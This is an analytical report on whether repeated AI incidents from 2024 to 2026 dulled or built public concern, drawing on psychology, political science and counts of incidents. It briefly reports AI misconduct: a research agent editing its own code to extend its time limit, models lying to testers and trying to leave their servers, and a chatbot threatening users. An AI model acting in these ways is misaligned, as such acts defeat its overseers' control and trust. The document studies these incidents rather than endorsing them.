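# Habituation to AI incidents, 2024–2026

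## What is the "no fire alarm" thesis, and how does it lead to a claim about habituation?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over AI risk, describes a typical one. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, to break into nine Mexican government agencies and access large amounts of private data. From 2024 to 2026, the press reported AI incidents almost daily, most of which caused moderate harm.

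The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, which are events or warnings that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet caused harm. For example, the "AI Scientist", a research program from the company Sakana, tried to modify its own code to give itself more time for a task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the race towards AI more capable than any human, cite that episode in *The Lemoine Effect*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

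People who fear far larger disasters from AI have long disagreed about how a steady run of AI incidents will affect public opinion. Some expect the incidents to alert people to the danger. Others expect habituation, a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus of about the same strength. They often start from a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would have no "fire alarm". But that essay is about embarrassment, so a claim about habituation needs a further premise.

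### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky argued that an ordinary fire alarm gets people to leave a building by creating common knowledge rather than by giving them evidence of a fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out for an alarm. When the alarm sounds, everyone knows that it is time to go, knows that the others know, and knows that nobody will think less of them for going. In the sense this debate has taken from Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once, even if it is weak evidence of danger.

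The thesis draws on an experiment in Latane and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, the figure was 10%. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three had behaved as students did alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98% of groups (one minus 0.25 cubed), but someone did so in only three of the eight, or 38%.

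Eight groups is a small sample, but later research points the same way. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a modest effect compared with the gap between 75% and 10%. The effect was smaller when people perceived the situation as dangerous, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. Most of this research concerns helping a stranger, so it applies only loosely to AI. If it does apply, the presence of others should weaken people's response most when an incident is moderate and ambiguous, and least when the danger is clear.

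The reason the students sat still is less settled than the numbers. In Yudkowsky's reading, each was afraid of looking panicky and tried to look calm while checking everyone else's reactions, which helped persuade the others that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley leaned towards a simpler explanation, that people take their cue from relaxed neighbours and never interpret the smoke as a danger. Either way, the students encountered the smoke only once, so the experiment does not show how repeated exposure affects people's responses.

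### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

The 2017 argument concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. Many researchers then thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and assumed that some later event would show everyone when to start. Yudkowsky replied that people could dispute every sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easy for a machine, and only a little about progress in AI. He took AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general, but anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

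Yudkowsky also doubted that insiders would see AGI coming. He argued that a technology two years away feels the same as one fifty years away to people who don't yet know how to build it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one three years later.

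He offered a test for people who think AGI has an even chance of arriving within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They imagine that everyone else holds the same estimate and agrees on what ought to follow from it. If the imagined case feels very different, their hesitation came from worry about what others would think of them, not from uncertainty about the date.

In the essay, Yudkowsky applied what he called the law of continued failure to governments and institutions. Under this law, an organisation that is already failing massively will not suddenly become competent at the next prod, because an organisation able to respond well to that prod would have avoided most of the earlier mistakes.

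Yudkowsky predicted that the reaction to signs of advancing AI would be muted from the start until very near the end, because the fear of looking foolish is as strong at the first sign as at the hundredth. Habituation would look different, because people would react at first and then react less as they grew tired of the signs. The events he had in mind were also capability milestones, and his argument has little to do with harm.

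Katja Grace (2021) thought Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms was wrong even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also collected social media posts from people who were ignoring alarms as they typed, including a resident who expected to sit through a real fire one day because the building's alarm went off so often. The resident was describing habituation, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account. If the alarm's effect never depended on there being a fire, false alarms should not weaken it. If they do weaken it, people were treating the alarm as evidence of fire, and a long series of harmless warnings about AI could lose their effect in the same way.

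### The added premise

Yudkowsky later supplied a version of that premise himself. In *The Lemoine Effect*, he and Soares start from Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. They generalise from his case that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm about AI, and does so too early. Others dismiss the alarm, correctly given the technology at the time. When the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, it is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as silly.

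They apply this to escapes from control in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, written in August 2025. By then AI models had lied to testers and tried to leave their servers, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". They predict that a slightly more determined attempt will not be news, and that a more competent one after that will be an old story. They concede that the attempts so far happened only some of the time and in contrived laboratory settings. A muted response to such weak evidence may be sound judgement, and a muted response to the first incident of its kind cannot be habituation, which requires repeated exposure.

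The usual name for the premise is "frog boiling", after the fable of the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* uses it for cases where people miss an event or its implications because they have gradually got used to a new normal. One example is the police use of drones to drop tear gas, which set off regional outrage in 2018 and again in 2024 but no lasting response. The post also warns that audiences may get used to AI-assisted cyberattacks in the same way. Frog boiling is a stronger claim than habituation as defined above, because it implies that people fail to react even as the harm grows.

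But the same post lists eight conditions that an event must meet before it produces effective action, and only two of them, suddenness and surprise, relate to habituation. The event must also happen, happen early enough, and make a visceral impression. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development, whereas a cyberattack might persuade them to buy AI defences instead. Somebody must also have a policy ready. If investigators never traced an engineered pandemic to the AI model that helped to make it, the public would stay calm about AI for a reason unrelated to fatigue. *Warning Shots*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds another reason: AI now advances so much from month to month that a casual reader of headlines sees only steady progress, much as a trackside spectator cannot tell a car doing 150 mph from one doing 400.

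### What counts as a warning shot

In this debate, a warning shot is a limited AI incident that leads people to act against a larger danger. The clearest example comes from outside AI. In 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions and may have started with a laboratory leak, but did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. People had not grown used to COVID-19, so even an enormous, new shock can fail to produce the response observers expected.

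The essayist Gwern objects that the definition of a warning shot includes its outcome. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened that time, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that has since been patched. People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot are saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft kept adjusting the system, the threats turned into jokes and songs, and when a new model from Meta could produce the same persona a year and a half later, people were no longer interested.

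These are two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that people can read a near miss in opposite ways, which is true even the first time one occurs. The second is that Sydney stopped being frightening because it stopped being novel. This is a claim about repetition, and Gwern supports it with an anecdote and an analogy with industrial accidents. Investigators of plant explosions and plane crashes routinely find earlier faults that staff had learned to live with because nothing had followed from them, which is called the normalisation of deviance. The analogy works well for engineers inside AI companies, who see the faults every day, but is weaker for the general public, most of whom may never have heard of Sydney.

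LessWrong users made the bluntest form of the prediction in the summer of 2026, while discussing the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One joked that there would be so many warning shots that people would beg the developers to stop, and that the developers would promise each time that they had fixed the problem. Another suggested that an event only counts as a warning shot if it is frightening relative to the ones before it. A third said they had barely felt anything because the incident had been so easy to predict, but they were still writing to journalists one by one to get it covered. This matters for measuring habituation, because a person's alarm can fade while their concern, and what they do about it, does not.

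### The case that concern builds

Grace had already sketched the alternative in 2021, in which embarrassment slows people down without paralysing them. As evidence gathers and discussion escalates, a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to follow. Concern keeps rising, with no single moment at which it becomes respectable. She did not claim that this process was fast enough.

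In August 2026 another LessWrong post argued more confidently against the idea that governments will do nothing until AI kills a large number of people. Its author reported watching more and more people become concerned over more than fifteen years, with the number growing much faster since the start of 2026. The post argued that people care about the danger but don't pay enough attention to it or understand it well enough, so events without deaths, such as the Hugging Face break-in, or public statements by experts can be enough to prompt action. Job losses might also create the political will. The post's newest argument was that a single AI incident could kill everyone, politicians included, so leaders who understand this should, out of self-interest, treat it as they would a possible war.

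The post cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments understood their destructive power before anyone had detonated one. The example only partly supports the argument, since governments used that early understanding to build the bomb, and the disarmament proposals that the post mentions came after Hiroshima. A commenter objected that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and change only after something visceral happens, though this could be a vivid fictional scenario rather than a real disaster. The fifteen years of growing concern are one person's impression from inside the field.

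These positions predict different things, and repeated measurements can distinguish them. If Yudkowsky's original thesis holds for incidents, reactions should be small from the beginning and stay small. If people have habituated, an incident in 2026 should draw less reaction than a comparable one in 2024. If concern accumulates, baseline concern, meaning the level of worry between incidents when none is dominating the news, should rise, however strongly people react to each incident. A weak reaction in the week after one incident is consistent with all three, and also with the public not having heard of the incident or not having connected it with AI. The evidence therefore has to show whether people and governments reacted less to each incident as incidents of similar severity continued from 2024 to 2026, and whether concern between incidents fell, held steady or rose.

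## How can repeated incidents dull a reaction, and how can they build one up?

The claim that people are getting used to AI incidents uses a term from psychology, "habituation", which has a narrower meaning there than in everyday speech. The opposing claim, that concern builds up, most resembles ideas from political science. Researchers in both fields have studied older hazards, such as tornadoes, oil spills and mass shootings, and their results suggest what each process should look like in the AI record.

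### What habituation involves

Habituation occurs even in organisms without a brain. The leaflets of *Mimosa*, the "sensitive plant", fold when touched, but if the touching continues they reopen and stop folding. A plant that stayed folded through every rain shower would get less light.

Psychologists describe habituation with a list of characteristics that dates from two papers published in 1966 and 1970. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), which came out of a 2007 meeting of researchers, changed little and added one characteristic, that some effects of habituation can last a long time. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) summarizes all ten. As a stimulus repeats, the response declines until it levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers. The decline is faster when the stimulus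 is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may produce hardly any decline. A different stimulus can bring back the response to the original one, which psychologists call dishabituation, but this works less well each time.

Habituation can explain only some weak reactions to AI incidents. People should get used to moderate, frequent incidents fastest, and most AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 fit that description. An incident that killed many people should draw a strong reaction even after many smaller ones. If a routine incident drew no reaction after several quiet months, that would count against habituation as the explanation, because the response should have partly recovered. Habituation is also fairly specific to the stimulus. Someone bored by stories of AI-written scams may still be startled by a model that escapes the restricted computing environment where its developer is testing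 it.

The return of a response rules out simpler explanations for its decline. A rat that stops working for food may just be full. If it starts again when the experimenter offers a different food, fullness cannot be the whole reason. Lloyd and colleagues recommend tests of this sort for telling habituation from satiation. Similarly, people may turn away from AI stories because they are tired of the news in general, in which case a new kind of AI incident would not renew their interest.

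Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, offers an explanation of why the response weakens. In his model, an organism receives noisy signals about its surroundings and combines them by Bayes' rule into an estimate of how intense the stimulus really is. The estimate has a mean, x̂, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the remaining uncertainty. The organism responds with a probability equal to the chance that the true intensity lies above a danger threshold, ψ:

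response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Repetition shrinks σ. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 1 and the estimate settles at 0.5. The probability of a response falls from 0.31 when σ is 1 to 0.16 when σ is 0.5 and 0.02 when σ is 0.25, because the organism has become surer that there is no danger. If the estimate settles at 1.5 instead, the same fall in uncertainty raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.84 and then to 0.98. This strengthening reaction to a repeated stimulus is called sensitisation.

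If Gershman is right, habituation is a reasonable inference from harmless experience, and people who shrug at the fiftieth minor chatbot error may be correct. His model also makes it harder to explain frog boiling, the claim that people stay calm even as the harm grows. The model's threshold is fixed, so worsening incidents eventually cross it, and the response should then grow with each one. For people to stay calm, the threshold would have to rise as they revise what they count as dangerous. But the model describes the reflexes of single organisms, so it doesn't show whether a society's threshold moves.

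Unlike a single organism, the members of a public also do not all encounter the same stimuli. Journalists see more AI incidents than most readers do, and may tire of a type of story before most readers have seen it twice.

### How concern might build up

The best-known account of fading public interest is a 1972 paper on environmental politics by the economist Anthony Downs, which Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs argued that American attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages. At first, some experts are alarmed but the public is not. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth stage interest declines, and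 in the fifth the issue enters a "twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was not exciting in itself. AI-enabled fraud fits fairly well, since it hurts relatively few people at a time while many others benefit from the same technology. But only one of the reasons he gave for the decline in interest, boredom, resembles habituation. He thought other people get discouraged, or find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it.

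Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had not yet discovered, because governments set up agencies and programmes during the alarm and these usually outlast it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, for example, was still running after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood sorted by policy area 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that they classed as peaking in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that activity falls from its peak, but not back to its earlier low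 level.

Individual policy areas differed from the average. Defence had 3% of its changes in the 1930s, 61% in the 1940s and then about 12% a decade. Housing and urban affairs also peaked in the 1940s, but had 17% before then and about 16% a decade afterwards. The data for the 1930s cover less than seven years and those for the 1970s run to mid-1982, which makes later activity look larger. Organisational activity peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it, so a count of official responses to an AI incident that stops a few weeks after the incident will miss some of them.

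Opinion polls from the same era show how attention can fade while concern lasts. The US research institute Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of polling in *environment an enduring concern*. By then, few people still named pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Answers to the "biggest problems" question alone would have suggested that Americans had lost interest.

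Downs said little about what sets off the alarm. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems often need a push from a crisis or disaster before officials notice them, and Thomas Birkland turned this into a testable concept, the potential focusing event. *During Disaster*, a 2021 article, recounts this history and describes such events as sudden and relatively rare. They do harm or suggest that greater harm is coming, and the public learns of them at almost the same time as policymakers.

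Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The earlier debate mattered as much as the spill, because it meant legislators already had something to pass. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland links to its intangible effects and an already highly polarised political arena.

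Birkland's definition also implies that incidents reported almost daily cannot each be a focusing event, because focusing events are rare. An AI incident would have to stand out from the rest to count as one. The LessWrong framework of eight conditions for a successful warning shot includes similar requirements. Its "sudden" condition requires the event, or its visceral effects, to happen quickly enough for a society to experience them as a single moment. Its "unexpected" condition requires that observers had not already predicted the event, since one they saw coming gives them no reason to reconsider. The event also has to be well outside what they thought plausible, or they may dismiss it as a one-off.

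An event can fail to surprise people the first time it happens, so a lack of surprise doesn't always mean they have become habituated. The framework's example is cyberattacks, which experts and film-makers have warned about for years. An AI-assisted attack on essential services would surprise people only if the damage were especially severe or the AI's contribution unexpectedly large.

Another theory explains why policy can stay the same for years and then change all at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that small communities of specialists often control an issue by presenting it as technical and dull. Outsiders leave it alone, and problems pile up with little response. If somebody redefines the issue as a public danger, new groups and other parts of government get involved at the same time. Policy then changes much more than the latest event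 would seem to justify.

The idea that repeated incidents build up a reaction is hard to refute, because any run of ignored incidents could be the quiet period before a burst. It can be tested only if something measurable grows during that period, such as baseline concern or the number of organised campaigners or draft laws.

### False alarms and real harms

Many tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The effect remained when they defined areas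 and periods differently. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from casualties, but a survey that asked people directly found evidence against their conclusion. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that in the south-eastern United States neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely, not less, to take shelter.

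Both results could be true if most people keep taking shelter but a small group at high risk stops, since a few people can account for most of the deaths. Neither study establishes this. The survey does undermine the idea that people accurately count false alarms and discount new warnings accordingly. If the same is true of AI, the public's impression of past warnings matters more than how many came true.

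Repeated false alarms and repeated harms also teach people different things. A resident who has had twenty tornado warnings and no tornado has evidence that warnings are unreliable, while a customer who has been through twenty data breaches has evidence that breaches are common and perhaps bearable. AI hazards that hurt nobody, such as a laboratory escape, can work like false alarms and weaken trust in the people who warned about them. An AI incident with victims cannot be a false alarm, but people may still get used to such incidents.

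The evidence that repeated data breaches cause "breach fatigue" is weaker than common use of the term suggests. In a 2015 survey by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, about a quarter of American adults recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year, and only 11% of those had stopped dealing with the company. A single survey cannot show that reactions declined, even if these results seem to reflect resignation. About a third of those affected also said that the breach had cost them nothing, so reactions may have been mild from the first breach. To show habituation, researchers would need to follow the same customers through several breaches of similar severity.

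Mass shootings are a harder case because they are not minor incidents. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), as described by UCLA Anderson Review, found that a single mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills over the following year in the legislature of the state where it happened, and that the effect grew with media coverage. Per death, mass shootings prompted about 80 times as many bills as ordinary gun homicides. Legislators were evidently still responding after dozens of shootings, which counts against complete habituation, though an average over many years can hide a decline.

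The contrast with ordinary homicides matters for AI because most AI harm comes in small, scattered incidents, which may move few legislators even if nobody has grown used to them. The direction of the response matters too. Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in laws that tightened gun restrictions after mass shootings, while Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened them. A count of official actions would have recorded this as a response to the shootings without showing that the laws did the opposite of what most people mean by a response.

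Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, studied shootings that happened to occur during waves of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, between 1987 and 2018. Mass shootings overall raised support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings raised support for gun legislation in both parties. An especially disturbing type of event may therefore change the views of people whom other such events don't affect.

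Gun policy also provides some evidence that repeated incidents can build up a reaction. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected campaigners to be better informed with each new wave of coverage and to have specific policies to promote, which earlier versions of the movement lacked. Their opponents had also organised, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new firearm restrictions.

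The clearest case of fading attention involves hurricanes. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to track interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each, with six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after it. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. With only six storms per period, though, differences between the storms could account for some of the drop. The researchers favour the explanation that people were overwhelmed by information, misinformation and political polarisation, which is different from growing used to hurricanes.

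### Shrinking reactions and growing concern

Reactions can fade while concern grows, as some simple arithmetic shows. The numbers here illustrate the logic and do not estimate anything about AI.

Suppose that the first AI incident provokes a reaction of 10 units and that each later incident provokes 70% as much as the one before, so the reaction to incident n is 10 × 0.7^(n−1). Suppose also that people carry over a fraction k of their concern from one incident to the next. Concern after incident n is then:

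C(n) = k × C(n−1) + 10 × 0.7^(n−1)

| Incident | New reaction | Concern if k = 0.9 | Concern if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 21.1 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 20.7 | 5.1 |

Two groups of people can habituate at the same rate, so that by the fifth incident their reaction has shrunk by about three-quarters, and still end up with different levels of concern. If one group keeps 90% of its concern between incidents, its total concern after the fifth is more than double what it was after the first, while a group that keeps half is about a third less concerned. A journalist who measured only the reaction to each incident would see no difference between the two groups.

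Concern rises when the new reaction exceeds the amount that faded since the last incident, which is (1−k) × C(n−1). With k at 0.9, the fifth incident adds 2.4 units after a loss of 2.1, so concern rises slightly. The sixth adds only 1.7 after a similar loss, and concern starts to fall. If reactions kept shrinking towards zero, concern would eventually fall for any k below 1. But psychologists find that habituated responses level off, and they may do so above zero. If the reaction settled at 2 units per incident, concern would settle at 2/(1−k), which is 20 units with k at 0.9 and 4 with k at 0.5.

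If the sixth incident is of a new and more serious kind and restores the reaction to its original 10 units, concern jumps to 29 in one case and 13.4 in the other. The jump is 10 units in both, so a poll that measured only the size of the reaction would give the same result for both. The cases differ in baseline concern, the level from which concern started, which was 19 units in the first and 3.4 in the second.

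The value of k also depends on timing. If half of people's concern fades in a month, monthly incidents give a k of 0.5, but fortnightly incidents give about 0.7, because concern has less time to fade between them. However, more frequent incidents also speed up habituation, which weakens the reaction.

This crude model treats the public as one person who hears about every incident, and it has no upper limit on concern. It also leaves out the possibility that people who are already worried react more strongly to the next incident, which would make concern grow faster than in the table.

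### Four tests

Identifying which of these processes is at work requires measuring the reaction separately from the concern that remains. Four tests together do this.

Researchers can test for habituation by comparing reactions to similar incidents, as measured by news coverage, searches and official statements. Pairs of similar type and severity are hard to find because AI systems and the harm they can do have changed so quickly. The test also cannot detect accumulation, because reactions fall at the same rate in both columns of the table.

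The response to a novel incident shows whether a weak reaction is habituation. A new and more serious kind of incident should revive the reaction of a habituated public. If dishabituation occurs, familiar incidents should also draw more attention for a while afterwards. A public that is tired of news, or that never cared, would respond weakly to the new incident too. If several such shocks occur in a row, each should restore less of the reaction than the one before.

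To find out whether concern has accumulated, pollsters would need to track its baseline level by asking the same question repeatedly, in quiet periods as well as after incidents. The Resources for the Future review reported that pollsters repeated questions less often than researchers would like, and its example shows why a question about the country's most important problem is a poor substitute. If baseline concern rose while reactions to individual incidents weakened, that would mean habituation and accumulation were happening together. The rise still wouldn't prove that incidents caused it, because worry about jobs or people's own experience with AI could also increase baseline concern.

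Official action per incident shows whether governments have habituated, regardless of how voters feel. It is the number of laws, investigations, restrictions and new agencies divided by the number of incidents. If incidents triple while official actions double, action per incident falls by a third even though governments are doing more, so the total has to be reported with the ratio. The count needs to allow for delay, since organisational change can follow the peak of public concern, and to record whether each action tightened or loosened control of AI. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, governments may also do almost nothing for long stretches before a burst of action.

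### Other reasons for silence

All four measures can be low for reasons unrelated to habituation. An AI incident leads to action only if people hear of it, think it is serious, connect it with AI, keep it in mind and can get governments to respond.

People may not react to an AI incident because they never heard of it. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* reports work by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues on why some events get a surge of coverage and very similar ones do not. Many unarmed Black men die at the hands of US police every year, and almost none of these deaths received anything like the coverage of George Floyd's in 2020. Boydstun pointed to the shocking video but saw nothing different in the underlying nature of the case. An AI incident that drew no public response may have lacked pictures. Researchers can check whether people knew about an incident by counting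 news stories and by polling people on whether they had heard of it.

People may react little to an incident because its harm was small or hard to feel. The LessWrong framework compares two cyberattacks that did not depend on AI. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, caused no physical damage, but the company halted the pipeline, and motorists faced shortages and began panic buying. The Ukrainian attack was more technically sophisticated but drew less public reaction because it disrupted daily life less. Comparisons between AI incidents therefore need to match the disruption people felt as well as the technical severity.

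An AI incident may leave public opinion of AI unchanged because people blame something else. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in September 2024, but the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026) reports that it did not change people's views on climate change or their intention to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policy. People can be horrified by a disaster without connecting it to a larger cause, or they may have made up their minds about that cause long before. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the public could blame the attackers, the victim's poor security or a hostile government. According to the LessWrong framework, most of the anger would go to a foreign adversary if the attack were part of a wider conflict. News coverage and polls about who was responsible can show whether people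 connected an incident with AI.

Public reaction to an incident may be weak because other news crowded it out. The August 2016 Louisiana flood happened during the Rio Olympics and a US presidential campaign. Yeo and Knox (2019), in *Public Attention to a Local Disaster Versus Competing Focusing Events*, compared Google searches about the flood with searches about other disasters and competing events at the time. The same method works for AI incidents. If searches about an incident were low in a week full of other major news, comparing them with searches about an earlier incident in a quiet week is unfair.

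Finally, people may have wanted action and not got it. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing Disasters?*, model one way this can happen with climate change. In their model, a disaster makes people more aware of the risk, so they value prevention more, but it also destroys output and forces spending on reconstruction, which leaves governments less money for prevention. Political deadlock can also prevent action without any budget problem, as when more gun bills were proposed after mass shootings but stricter laws did not become more common. In such cases, proposals and public support stay high even though measures are not enacted, whereas habituated officials would stop making proposals too.

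## How many AI incidents were there, and did news coverage keep pace?

People can become habituated to AI incidents only if incidents keep happening. Two running counts cover the period, and both rose steeply. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive, launched in 2020, whose editors decide which press reports and other submissions describe an AI incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is the OECD's automated count of incidents and hazards in the news. Both counts depend on journalists, so they are of limited use for judging whether journalists lost interest.

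### About one a day

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the AIID held 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Index's earlier figure of 149 for 2023. The AIID therefore averaged about 12 incidents a month in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. The OECD's monthly count is roughly ten times larger. It peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326 a month.

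The AIID also numbers incidents in the order editors add them, so the numbers show how fast the database grows. Atherton (2024), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a series of posts on the database's blog, reported 46 new entries for August and September 2024. Atherton (2025) listed 101 for August to October 2025, and three posts from 2026 extend the series to July 2026. The entry for October 2024 to July 2025 in the table below comes from the gap in numbering between two posts. The last row comes from the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, which showed Incident 1697 on 21 September 2026.

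| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | 46 | 23 |
| October 2024–July 2025 | 346 | 35 |
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| 1 August–21 September 2026 | at least 79 | about 46 |

The two series show different patterns of growth. In the Index, incidents grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. But editors added entries at a nearly constant rate of about 35 a month from October 2024 to April 2026, and the pace jumped only after that. This steady rate may reflect how many cases the editors could process as much as how many occurred. Stanford HAI notes that human review produces better records than automation, but that editors add cases more slowly and their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents.

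Surveys of business leaders outside China, run by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, provide a check on these figures that does not depend on press coverage. In both years, 8% of respondents said their organisations had experienced an AI incident. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents became more frequent at the companies that had them, but the share of companies affected did not grow. That fits a real increase, though a smaller and more concentrated one than the Index's totals suggest.

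### Old cases and research passes

Many of the AIID's new entries describe old events. Editors added incidents 1471 to 1592 between May and July 2026, but only 41 of those 122 have a recorded date in those three months. Most of the others happened earlier in 2026 or in 2025, and one dates from 2020. The 2024 batch also included deepfake pornography cases from 2018 and 2020. The jump from 36 to 49 entries a month therefore mostly does not reflect a sudden increase in harm in the summer of 2026.

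Some of the jump came from one editor's searches. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then working back through local coverage to find earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 classed as political. Without them the batch would have 133 entries, or 44 a month, which is still well above the earlier rate. The previous three months had a similar bias, because Atherton had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites. These searches improved the archive's coverage of countries that English-language news neglects, but they also made its growth a poor measure of the growth of harm.

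The backlog can also hide recent events. Several incidents involving AI agents occurred or drew further coverage near the end of July 2026, but editors processed them too late for that batch. Counts for recent months therefore tend to be too low, and the totals for past years keep changing as editors find more cases, so Stanford HAI warns that its figures may not match those on the AIID's site.

### What the OECD's software counts

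The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure used since November 2024. A commercial service called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The software compares summaries to merge duplicate events.

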